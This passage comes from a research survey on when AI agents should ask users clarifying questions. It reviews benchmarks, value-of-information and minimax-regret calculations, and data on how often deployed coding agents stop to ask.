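In three of the four conditions, runs in which the agent stated an assumption lost more quality than runs in which it noticed nothing. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents tend to notice the worst gaps, so the two groups of questions probably differed in difficulty from the start. Their measure also doesn't count the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the reader can see at once what to correct, as when a report opens with "I have assumed that you mean adults in Europe".

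### Missing goals and missing rules

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares gaps in a request that stop an agent from working with gaps that don't. It uses 48 computer tasks, each with one complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. In one file task, the complete version specifies the line count of a summary, the version with an ambiguous goal asks for a "suitable" summary, and the version with no goal names the file but doesn't say what to produce. Context includes which data source to trust, and constraints are rules about what the agent may touch, such as a ban on opening private profiles.

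The researchers ran five models in each of four harnesses, three times per version, for 20,160 runs in all. They scored whether the agent completed the work separately from whether it followed the rules, and a run succeeded only if the agent did both.

| Version of the task | Completed | Complied | Succeeded | Estimated gain in success from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | |
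| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 6.6 points |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 24.1 points |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 6.6 points |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 9.6 points |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 3.1 points |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2 points |

Agents mostly failed to finish when the request left out the goal, but they finished as often as ever when it left out the rules, and every finished run broke a rule. The agents aren't entirely to blame, because they were scored on rules that the request never mentioned, and nobody can be expected to ask about every prohibition a user might have in mind. Still, the result shows that a missing rule is hard to notice because, like a missing party size, it doesn't stop the agent from continuing.

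The last column is an estimate, because no one answered the agents' questions. Huang and colleagues took each run in which an agent asked something and replaced its result with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. If $C$ is 1 for a run that contains a question and 0 otherwise, $J$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and $F$ is the success rate on the complete version, the average gain is:

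$$g = E[C(F - J)]$$

Suppose agents ask in 30% of runs, all those runs fail, and the same systems succeed 80% of the time with complete instructions. The estimated gain is then 0.3 × 0.8, or 24 percentage points, close to the figure for a missing goal. The average gain across ambiguous and missing goals is about 15 points.

For constraints, the gain is only 3.2 points, and average compliance rises by 4.5 points, to about 30%. The small gain shows mainly that agents seldom asked, rather than that clarification does little to prevent rule-breaking, because the formula gives credit only for questions that agents actually asked. No run with missing constraints succeeded, so if the runs with questions would otherwise have had the usual 76.5% success rate, the gain means that agents asked in about 4% of runs. By the same formula, an agent that asked every time and received a full answer would gain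 76.5 points.

The estimate also overstates the benefit of the questions that agents did ask. It assumes that any question, however narrow, gets the agent all the missing information, and that the agent then works as well as if it had known everything from the start. The models that Pu and colleagues tested usually did worse than that, even when the user answered their questions.

How often a system asked depended more on the harness than on the model. Agents in a harness called NullClaw asked in 26.6% of incomplete runs on average, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. A finding that a certain model "rarely asks" may therefore partly reflect the harness it ran in.

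### Misunderstandings that neither side notices

So far, each gap has been information that the user left out. A user and an agent can also mean different things when both think they have all the information they need. Suppose Dana asks her agent to book a table at "the Harbour", which has two branches. Her phone's log mentions only the branch near her office, but she means the other one. The agent books the branch in the log and reports that it has booked the Harbour, and Dana thanks it. Neither has any reason to ask a question until her guests arrive at the wrong place.

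Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, study this in conversations between people. In the Map Task, one person guides another along a route, and each has a map that the other can't see. The maps differ in places, so that a landmark may appear twice on the guide's map and once on the follower's. The guide says "the wheat fields", meaning one of two, and the follower thinks of the only one there is. For each such expression, Zhu and colleagues record four beliefs:

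1. what the speaker means
2. what the listener takes it to mean
3. what the speaker thinks the listener understood
4. what the listener thinks the speaker meant

Two people misunderstand each other when their beliefs differ. If each also thinks the other shares their belief, both think they agree, and Zhu and colleagues call this "silent intent fixing". Someone who compares only the two people's own beliefs can tell that they disagree but not whether either has noticed. Predicting whether anyone will ask for clarification also requires knowing what each person thinks the other believes.

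Misunderstandings were uncommon in these conversations, affecting 5.5% of expressions in one part of the data and 9.1% in the other, and they were hard to detect at the time. Zhu and colleagues first tried to infer the beliefs from the conversation immediately around each expression, but did worse than a rule that always gave the same answer. Often they could identify a mismatch only from what came later, when somebody corrected a mistake, contradicted the other person or failed at the task, so they let GPT-5 read the rest of the conversation before it filled in the missing beliefs. With all four beliefs, their method found 65% of the misunderstandings in the test conversations. It found 26% when they removed the cases that depended on beliefs about the other person's beliefs.

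These figures describe detection with hindsight, which an agent doesn't have mid-conversation. The third and fourth beliefs are also GPT-5's inferences. One of the paper's authors checked a sample of 60 expressions without seeing the model's answers and agreed with about 80% of them, but nobody asked the original speakers what they had thought.

If many mismatches leave no trace at the time, an agent can't catch them all by examining a request more carefully. Ask recall doesn't capture them well either, because the measure depends on a list of details the user left out, and Dana did name a restaurant. A more promising safeguard is for the agent to report details that would expose a mistake. "I've booked the Harbour on Mill Street for six at eight" gives Dana a chance to object in time, which "I've booked the Harbour" does not. People in the Map Task can't look at each other's maps, but an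 agent can easily show its user what it is about to do.

### How often a deployed agent asks

The evidence above comes from tests in which researchers deliberately left something out. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) instead analyses records of ordinary use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped itself more often than people interrupted it. Cosmic, a software vendor, gives these rates on its blog as 16.4% of turns for Claude's questions and 7.1% for human interruptions.

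Anthropic also sorted the reasons for Claude's stops:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only 13% of the stops were explicitly about an unclear request, although offering a choice also helps find out what the user wants. Requests for credentials resemble the sold-out items in iPrefBench, because an agent without a password can't continue and hardly needs to notice anything.

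Anthropic interprets the rise in Claude's questions on more complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. That may be right, but complex tasks also involve more decisions, so an agent that asked about a fixed share of decisions would show the same rise. Anthropic warns that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions, and that product features such as a mode for planning before acting may affect the count. Claude also sorted the conversations, and the researchers could not check them by hand because of privacy rules.

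An agent can readily stop to ask and still have the low recall found in iPrefBench. Claude Opus 5 sent its owner 46 messages in 130 phone tasks, about one for every three tasks, but missed more than half of what it needed to ask. Claude Code stopped to ask in 16.4% of turns, which could go with high or low recall, because nobody knows how many details its users had left out. The situations also differ in ways that should encourage asking in Claude Code. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, and the sessions in the sample were interactive, so a person was often close at hand. In the experiment by Pu and colleagues, telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was waiting to help raised the number of questions by over 40%.

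The interruptions may reveal more about what Claude Code misses. According to Anthropic, users supplied missing technical context or corrected something in 32% of them. In some of these cases, the user had presumably noticed a gap that the agent had not. Estimating recall would require checking which corrections concerned things Claude could have asked about beforehand, and adding the mistakes users discovered only after the work was finished.

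## Judging whether a question is worth asking

An agent that notices a gap in a request still has to decide whether to ask about it. A question takes some of Dana's time, and her answer may not change what the agent does next. Decision theory gives a rule for weighing the expected benefit of her answer against the time it takes her to give it.

### The value of an answer

The value of information is how much better the agent's expected result becomes if it learns the answer before acting. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this idea, which dates from the 1960s, to language agents. For a question $q$:

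$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_{y} p(y)\,\max_a EU(a \mid y) \;-\; \max_a EU(a)$$

Here $y$ is a possible answer, $p(y)$ is its probability and $a$ is an action. $EU$ is expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how good the results would be. In the first term, the agent chooses the best action after hearing the answer, while in the second it must choose one action now. The agent should ask if the difference is greater than the utility lost by asking.

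Suppose Dana's agent knows everything about her dinner except the time. She wants seven o'clock with probability 0.6 and eight o'clock otherwise. A correct booking is worth 10, a wrong one is worth −5, and asking a question subtracts 1. If the agent books seven o'clock now, its expected result is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4. If it asks, it will book the right time, which is worth 10, or 9 after subtracting 1 for the question. The value of information is 10 − 4 = 6, which is more than 1, so the agent should ask.

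Now suppose the agent wrongly puts the probability of seven o'clock at 0.95. It expects 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−5) = 9.25 from booking at once. It therefore values the answer at only 0.75, less than asking would subtract from the result, so it doesn't ask. The real expected result of booking at once is still 4.

To find the point at which the agent stops asking, let $p$ be the probability it gives to seven o'clock, when that is the likelier time. Booking now is worth $10p - 5(1-p)$, or $15p - 5$, so

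$$\text{VoI} = 10 - (15p - 5) = 15(1 - p)$$

The value of asking exceeds its cost of 1 when $p$ is below 14/15, or about 0.93. An agent can therefore value Dana's dinner and her time correctly, do the arithmetic correctly, and still fail to ask only because it is overconfident. In the extreme case, an agent never notices that the time is open. It in effect gives the app's default a probability of 1, so asking about the time has no value.

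Higher stakes make this mistake less likely. If a wrong booking were worth −100, the break-even probability would rise to about 0.99, and the agent that was 95% sure would ask.

People seem to follow this rule only roughly. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) had 125 people choose replies to questions such as "What drinks do you have?" When the customer's tastes were uncertain and the list was long, more of them chose to ask what the customer wanted. When the list was short, they chose to recite it. That fits the theory, since reciting a short list takes little effort and suits every customer, so asking first would add little.

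In a second experiment, about 120 people rated how likely they were to ask before following an instruction, such as fetching a pot from "the cabinet". Having two cabinets instead of one raised the rating for asking by about 20 points on a 100-point scale. A third cabinet raised it no further, although it lowered the chance of guessing right from a half to a third. Higher stakes, such as the risk of breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, added only about 4.5 points. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that people ask in proportion to the risk of substantial loss, but participants in this experiment responded mainly to whether there was any doubt at all. They also didn't have to think of asking, because the clarifying question was on the list of responses they rated.

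### Information gain

Many methods choose questions by their information gain, which is how far the agent can expect the answer to shrink its uncertainty. Some researchers also use it as a reward in training. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Dana's choice between seven and eight, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, carries 0.97 bits of uncertainty. Suppose the agent also doesn't know whether the dinner is for a birthday or for work, and thinks both equally likely. The occasion carries 1 bit, slightly more than Dana's choice, but asking about it wouldn't change the booking because the agent would book the same table either way.

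| Question | Information gain | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| "Seven or eight?" | 0.97 bits | 6 |
| "Is it a birthday or a work dinner?" | 1 bit | 0 |

An agent that maximizes information gain asks about the birthday. The two measures tend to agree in guessing games, where the whole task is to name a hidden item, but they can differ whenever some facts about a person are irrelevant to the task.

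An answer can also be useful without reducing uncertainty much. If the restaurant requires a large deposit, the agent may be almost sure that Dana will agree to pay, but it still needs her permission. In a one-step calculation, *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) shows that an answer has positive value only if it changes the agent's beliefs, what the agent is authorized to do, or the value of its later actions.

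### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to put meetings in the calendar. It estimated the probability that the user wanted this, then chose whether to act, ask or do nothing. Asking is less annoying than an unwanted action but slower than a wanted one, so it tends to be best when the probability is moderate.

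Dana's numbers illustrate this. Suppose that performing the service is worth 10 if the user wants it and −5 if not, doing nothing is worth 0, and a question again subtracts 1. Asking and then following the answer is worth 9 if the user wants the service and −1 if not. The program should do nothing if the probability that the user wants the service is below 0.1, ask if it is between 0.1 and 0.8, and act if it is above 0.8.

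These thresholds depend on the circumstances. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should then require more confidence before acting. LookOut came with default utilities, but users could replace them or set the two thresholds directly.

### Questions that are valuable only together

LookOut made one decision at a time, whereas *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) treats finding out what someone wants as a series of decisions. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models an agent that acts step by step to maximize its reward while part of the situation stays hidden. The agent assigns probabilities to what the hidden part might be and updates them after each observation. Here, the hidden part is the user's preferences. Each question carries a penalty in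 reward, and its answer may be wrong. The process ends when the agent makes a decision for the user.

A question can be worthless alone but useful as the start of a series. In Boutilier's example, six outcomes form a circle. The user loves two neighbouring outcomes and dislikes the other four, but the system doesn't know which two. The system can gamble on any neighbouring pair, getting either outcome with equal probability, or choose a safe seventh outcome.

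If we take the midpoint of each range Boutilier gives, a loved outcome is worth 0.95, a disliked one 0.05 and the safe one 0.75. Without asking, any gamble is worth 0.35 on average, so the system should play safe. Suppose it asks about one outcome and learns that the user loves it. Two pairs are still possible, and the best gamble is now worth (0.95 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.725. That is still below 0.75, so the system would play safe whatever the answer, and the question by itself has zero value. But a second question would identify the pair and raise the result to 0.95. Three accurate answers are always enough to identify the pair, even if the first is unlucky, and each question reduces the result by only 0.02.

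An agent that looks one question ahead therefore asks nothing here, even if its probabilities are perfectly accurate. Looking further ahead is difficult in practice. Boutilier's program, which relied on rough approximations, often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions.

### Doing without probabilities

Unlike the rules so far, minimax regret doesn't need probabilities, which an overconfident agent gets wrong. As in the Rock, Paper, Scissors example, an action's regret is the reward lost by not making the best choice, which here depends on what the user wants. The agent finds each action's largest possible regret and picks the action for which this is smallest. It can keep asking questions until that regret is low enough.

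Booking seven o'clock or eight o'clock has a maximum regret of 15, because Dana may want the other time. Suppose the restaurant also has a table at half past seven, which would be worth 6 to her whichever time she wants. Booking it has a maximum regret of 4, so the agent would choose it if it couldn't ask. But 4 is still more than the value lost by asking a question, so an agent that compares the two would ask, even if it were 95% sure that she wanted seven.

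The drawback of this protection is that the agent takes remote possibilities as seriously as likely ones. It would ask even if Dana had dined at seven on a hundred Fridays in a row. The agent can also still be overconfident, because if it wrongly rules out eight o'clock, it will expect no regret from booking seven.

### Assistance games and corrections

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds on assistance games, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016. In these games, a person and a machine share a reward that depends on a goal only the person knows at the start. A machine that is unsure of the goal has a reason to ask, because the answer may raise the shared reward, so it doesn't need a separate rule for asking. If the machine is certain of the goal, it has no such reason, even if it is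 wrong.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues allow for people correcting the agent after it has acted. Suppose Dana can fix a wrong booking by sending a message, and the only harm is her trouble, valued at 2. Booking seven without asking is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2, slightly more than the 9 from asking first. Guessing can therefore be sensible, provided Dana notices the mistake while the other table is still free.

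### Calculating the value with a language model

In 2026, researchers built agents that do this calculation before each question. In Dong and colleagues' method, a language model first gives a probability to each thing the user might want. For each candidate question, it then estimates how likely each answer is and how that answer would change those probabilities. A program computes the value of each question and subtracts a penalty for asking it. The agent asks the question with the highest result if that result is positive, and otherwise acts.

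Dong and colleagues tested this on guessing animals, diagnosing diseases, choosing flights and shopping online. They compared it with methods that ask a fixed number of questions or stop at a set level of confidence, using the best settings for each. Their method did at least as well as the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The table gives Gemini 2.5 Flash's average reward, minus the penalty for asking questions, on the animal and disease games combined.

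| Cost of a question | Value of information | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0, by never asking |

An agent that asks only when it expects a net gain should, on average, do no worse than one that never asks. Unless the −0.96 in the last row is due to chance, the model must have overestimated how much the answers would help. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases. Errors in probability can thus lead a model to ask too many questions as well as too few.

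Nguyen-Hien and colleagues extended the idea to open-ended conversation with a method called REVOIR. A language model writes several guesses about what the user means and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's possible answers to a question and scores the actions it could take after each one. The agent asks the question if the expected result of asking, minus a penalty for asking, is better than that of acting without it.

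On a set of ambiguous factual questions, two versions that tried to reduce uncertainty instead were nearly as accurate as REVOIR but, with GPT-5.4-mini, needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifications. When users could correct wrong answers, REVOIR asked less and needed fewer questions and corrections in total. In tests with a small Llama model, only REVOIR adapted in this way.

REVOIR also did well at planning meals for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Without examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied about 50% of preferences, roughly the same as an agent that always asked, while asking one-eleventh as many questions. With examples, it satisfied 56% to 59%, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions. Some of that lead may come from the examples and from how REVOIR chooses among several plans, rather than from better questions.

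General reasoning did not substitute for calculating whether a question was worth asking. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave it a standard prompt and raised its reasoning effort above the low setting. They think the model used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to consider whether it needed to know more.

Both methods look only one question ahead, so they could miss a series of questions like Boutilier's. The tests also used mostly simulated users, and nobody has yet shown that real people find these agents' questions worth answering.

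### Telling a gap that matters from one that doesn't

If the same action is best whatever the answer, the value of information is zero and the question isn't worth asking. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models recognize this when allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching people in pairs. The model must choose whether to act, ask about a preference, ask which decision rule the group wants to use, or propose relaxing a constraint that makes the request impossible.

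The tasks come in pairs that share the same kind of difficulty, such as a missing preference, but only one task in each pair requires the model to ask or relax something before acting. In one example, four people are choosing an apartment and want whoever is worst off to do as well as possible.

| | First choice | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident 1 | D | C | A | B |
| Resident 2 | D | B | A | C |
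| Resident 3 | A | C | B | D |
| Resident 4 | B | D | A | C |

Apartment A is best because nobody ranks it below third, while each of the others is somebody's last choice. Suppose the model doesn't know whether Resident 1 prefers A or C. A is best either way, so the model should act. Now suppose it doesn't know whether Resident 1 prefers A or B. If Resident 1 prefers B, A becomes that person's last choice and B becomes the best apartment, so the model should ask. Each task leaves out one of Resident 1's comparisons, but only the second comparison affects the decision.

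The same applies to a missing rule. D wins whether the group wants the lowest total of ranks or the most first choices, so the model doesn't need to ask which. But if no apartment meets both the rent limit and the commuting limit, asking about preferences won't help, and the model should propose changing one of the limits.

Li and colleagues used exact solvers to find the correct decision for each of 4,320 tasks. In half of them, the correct decision was to act immediately.

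| Model | All decisions correct | Both correct in a pair | Preference tasks: decisions correct | Preference tasks: both correct in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 85.6% | 95.5% | 92.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.5% | 83.0% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.2% | 76.4% | 90.3% | 81.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.5% | 70.4% | 88.5% | 79.4% |

When preferences leave the answer open, the leading models usually choose correctly. Most of their mistakes were unnecessary questions or proposals. GPT-6 Astra failed to act in 14% of the tasks where it should have acted, but made mistakes in fewer than 1% of the tasks where it had to ask or relax something. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 22% and 4%.

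In iPrefBench, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 5 asked for only about a quarter of the details it needed. But the phone agent had to find the gaps itself, whereas Li and colleagues showed the model the gap and listed asking among the possible responses. Claude Sonnet 5 also asked many useless questions as a phone agent once Ning and colleagues made it list what was missing. A model may overlook most gaps and still ask needlessly about those it notices.

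The decisions also depended on how the prompt described the answer. On half of the tasks, Li and colleagues tried a prompt that spelled out the required format, then one that also asked for evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference. The table gives the share of pairs with both decisions correct.

| Model | Original prompt | Explicit format | Format and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
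| GPT-6 Astra | 85.7% | 89.2% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.4% | 91.6% | 94.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.1% | 81.7% | 88.7% |

Calculating the value of information consists mostly of working out the best action for each possible answer, and these models evidently do that better when the prompt requires it. However, the format alone sometimes made a bigger difference. On a separate set of preference pairs with closely matched wording, it raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 43.9% to 97.8% without adding any facts about the task. A low score on such a test may therefore be weak evidence about a model's judgement.

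The tasks also leave out the hardest part of Dana's case, which is judging whether an answer would matter enough to justify asking. They don't give probabilities for the missing preferences or a penalty for asking, so the model only has to tell whether an answer could matter.

### Guessed costs and missing possibilities

An agent in ordinary use has to guess how much of a burden a question is, and a small error can reverse its decision. If the agent is 90% sure that Dana wants seven, the answer is worth 1.5, so the agent should ask if the burden is 1 but not if it is 2. Asking Dana for the numbers may not help much because, as Boutilier notes, people find it very hard to quantify their own preferences.

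Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question, although a tenth question probably annoys people more than a first. Pu and colleagues list three drawbacks of asking: the interruption, the delay while the agent waits, and the loss of trust if it asks too often. They measure how much an agent's results improve per question but leave it to future work to combine this with the drawbacks. They describe GPT-5.2 as asking too much and the Gemini models as asking too little, but nobody can say exactly how much is too much without putting a value on the harm a question does.

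Whether a question is worth asking also depends on what else the person has to do. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that put questions to the same person, who is only sometimes available and answers one question at a time. Each agent can ask, search its records for the answer, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. If an agent asks something it could have found by searching, it may delay a question that only the person can answer.

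Searching becomes less promising with each failure. Let $r$ be the probability that the records contain the answer and $s$ the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After $k$ failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

$$\frac{r s (1-s)^k}{1 - r + r(1-s)^k}$$

If $r$ is 0.8 and $s$ is 0.5, the next attempt has a 40% chance of success at first, 33% after one failure and 25% after two, so at some point it becomes better to ask. An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, because it can do that work while it waits for an answer.

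Wang and colleagues prove that any ranking based on each task alone will sometimes fail to put the questions in the best order. Their method instead estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, it came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average and cut costs by 18% to 31% compared with three common rules. These figures assume that the agents know the probabilities and costs and that every answer is correct.

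Even with better estimates of the burden of asking, an agent can overlook answers it hasn't considered. Suppose Dana wants lunch at one o'clock, but her agent considers only seven and eight in the evening. If it asks which, she can tell it about lunch, but its estimate of the question's value didn't include that possibility. If it is confident enough in seven, it won't ask at all. REVOIR used five guesses about the user's meaning on the factual questions, and Dong and colleagues fixed the possible actions and questions in advance. Minimax regret has the same weakness, since it covers only the possibilities on its list. None of these methods can value a question about something the agent hasn't recognized as uncertain.

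## Drawing out preferences over several turns

Suppose Dana wants her agent to find a restaurant for her mother's birthday. The agent asks, "What kind of place would you like?" and she replies, "Somewhere nice, not too far, where we can hear each other." Her answer helps but is incomplete. It didn't occur to her to mention that her mother struggles with stairs. Her remark about hearing each other is an indirect request for a quiet room. She would drive further for better food, but the agent can't tell how much further. She has no opinion about private dining rooms because she doesn't know that any nearby restaurant has one.

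People also reveal their wishes gradually in conversation with each other. *τ-Rec-Books* (Narasimhan and Narasimhan, 2026) reports figures for 11,348 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. People stated 36% of their first requirements about genre, era or origin unprompted, 52% in answer to a question and 12% only after hearing a suggestion. A recommender that never asked questions would have missed many of these requirements, and one that only asked questions could still have missed the last 12%.

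### Letting the model write the questions

Older systems for finding out preferences, such as Boutilier's, chose from a fixed set of questions. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) let GPT-4 write its own questions, and called this generative active task elicitation, or GATE. Participants spent five minutes answering GPT-4's questions about which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what makes an email address valid. Depending on the version, GPT-4 asked open-ended questions, asked yes-or-no questions or made up examples for the person to judge. It then predicted the person's judgements on new cases. In six of ten comparisons, it predicted better after a conversation than from a paragraph the person had written about their preferences, though not all of these differences were statistically significant.

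One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" but later accepted one ending in ".edu". The rule was clear and sincere, but it didn't match the participant's decision about an actual address.

### Travel preferences given as hints

*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could draw out preferences over up to 20 turns while planning a trip. The simulated user says at the start which bookings the trip needs, such as a flight and a hotel, but gives no preferences about them. It reveals a preference when the agent asks about the relevant aspect, and reveals a random one if the agent goes too many turns without progress. In both cases it only hints at the preference. For example, a user who wants a direct flight says that they keep a tight schedule and like to spend little time in transit.

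The table shows the share of all preferences that four models learned by asking, and how often they chose an option that met every preference for a booking. Qian and colleagues ran the test twice, first allowing one answer per booking, then several.

| Model | One answer: obtained by asking | One answer: correct | Several answers: obtained by asking | Several answers: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
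| GPT-4o | 24.1% | 36.1% | 13.1% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.9% | 32.8% | 28.8% | 68.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26.3% | 31.8% | 30.7% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 21.8% | 10.2% | 39.8% |

When agents could give only one answer, scores were low, and even the best model did only modestly better than guessing. Each booking had ten wrong options and three or four correct ones, plus some irrelevant entries that were easier to rule out. An agent that ignored the irrelevant entries and picked at random from the rest would be right about a quarter of the time. When agents could give several answers, GPT-4o doubled its success rate while learning about half as much from the user. It evidently listed more options instead of finding out which one the user wanted.

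Only about a quarter of the messages the three leading models sent to the user probed a real preference. Some misses are unavoidable, since an agent can't know in advance that a user doesn't care about seat width. Allowing more turns didn't reliably raise scores, because longer conversations often became repetitive or drifted off topic.

### Users who volunteer what they want

If elicitation is the weak step, agents should do much better with users who volunteer their preferences. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests this as part of a benchmark with three tasks: playing 20 Questions, answering a question for a person with one to three hidden preferences, and summarizing a text for a person with three. The simulated user normally answers only what the assistant asks. After every exchange, the assistant produces a full answer, and a judge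 model ends the conversation once an answer satisfies every preference.

Success ranged from 32% to 98%, depending largely on the topic. With three hidden preferences, all four models succeeded about 90% of the time on medical questions but only 20% to 50% of the time on shopping. The order of questions also mattered. In one case, the user wanted restaurants in Mumbai and avoided spicy food. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisine, then restaurant style, then dietary restrictions, and found the preference on the third turn. Qwen2.5-7B asked which region's cooking the user preferred, then which of its dishes, then which festivals the user would attend, and didn't ask about dietary restrictions until the fifth turn.

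For the summaries, Tsaknakis and colleagues also tried an active user, who could ignore the assistant's question and comment on a draft instead.

| Texts | Model | User only answers | User volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 78% | 98% |
| News | GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 100% |
| Wikipedia | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67% | 80% |
| Wikipedia | GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 98% |
| Patents | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 80% | 96% |
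| Patents | GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 100% |

On average, the failure rate fell from about 27% to 5%. These models can write the summary a person wants once they know that person's preferences, much as o3 could persuade the MindGames bot when shown the bot's values.

However, the comparison changes two things at once. The active user can volunteer preferences, but can also see each draft and complain when the assistant has ignored a preference already stated. Those complaints help the assistant use preferences it has already been given rather than elicit new ones. When Tsaknakis and colleagues sorted the models' mistakes on the question-answering task, the most frequent were forgetting or contradicting a stated preference and applying it only partly. So the experiment shows that elicitation is one of the models' weak points, but it probably exaggerates the weakness.

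Narasimhan and Narasimhan made a cleaner comparison with four recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each agent had to recommend one book from a catalogue of 20,000. The request was the same in every version, and the versions differed only in when the simulated reader revealed each requirement. When the reader stated everything at the start, the agents succeeded 97.5% of the time. When the reader stated one requirement and gave the rest only if asked, success fell to 75.6%, mainly because agents didn't ask. After the researchers added an instruction to ask first about requirements the user might not have stated, every agent succeeded at least 93.1% of the time.

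That is good evidence that the obstacle here was asking about preferences rather than using the answers. But these preferences are about the easiest kind to draw out, because they concern a few fields, such as genre, language and year, and one question that names all of them gets every answer.

### Preferences that give way or appear late

*ACCORD* (2026) tests agents on preferences that are harder to work with. It includes 100 shopping tasks in a simulated shop with over a million products, and 100 travel tasks with two to four bookings each. It distinguishes four kinds of preference, all of which appear in a shopping scenario where a user who has moved to a plant-based diet wants a protein powder for morning smoothies.

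| Kind of preference | In the scenario | When the simulated user reveals it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated | Dairy-free, gluten-free, at most $45 | When the agent asks about it | 1 if met, otherwise 0 |
| Flexible | No genetically modified ingredients | When asked, but admits to being flexible only if the agent has difficulty | 1 if met, otherwise 0.4 |
| Unachievable | Strawberry flavour | When asked, but agrees to vanilla only after hearing that strawberry is unavailable | 1 for vanilla, otherwise 0 |
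| Triggered | A pack of 19 servings | Only when the agent mentions that size | 1 if met, otherwise 0 |

If the agent buys the right sort of product, its outcome score is the average over the $n$ preferences:

$$\text{outcome score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the score for preference $i$. An agent that never finishes gets nothing.

A good conversation about the powder takes several turns. The agent asks about dietary needs and the budget, and the user gives their preferences one at a time. When the agent asks about flavour, the user says "strawberry". The agent searches, finds no strawberry powder that fits, and says so, and the user settles for vanilla. The agent then describes a particular tub, including its 19 servings, and the user says this is the size they want.

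Suppose another agent does everything except mention the size, and buys a tub of 30 servings. It meets five of the six preferences and scores 0.83. If it also replaces strawberry with chocolate without consulting the user, it scores 0.67. If the powder contains genetically modified ingredients as well, it scores 3.4 out of 6, or 0.57.

The table gives average scores for three of the five models tested, and the share of tasks in which the model satisfied every preference.

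| | Unstated | Flexible | Unachievable | Triggered | All satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.23 | 25.7% |
| Shopping: GPT-5.1 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 25.0% |
| Shopping: DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 20.0% |
| Travel: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 21.0% |
| Travel: GPT-5.1 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 6.0% |
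| Travel: DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 13.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best model overall, but the share of tasks in which it satisfied every preference never reached 30%. This is a strict standard, especially for the trips, which have about eleven preferences each. An agent that met each of eleven preferences with 90% probability, independently of the others, would meet all of them only 31% of the time.

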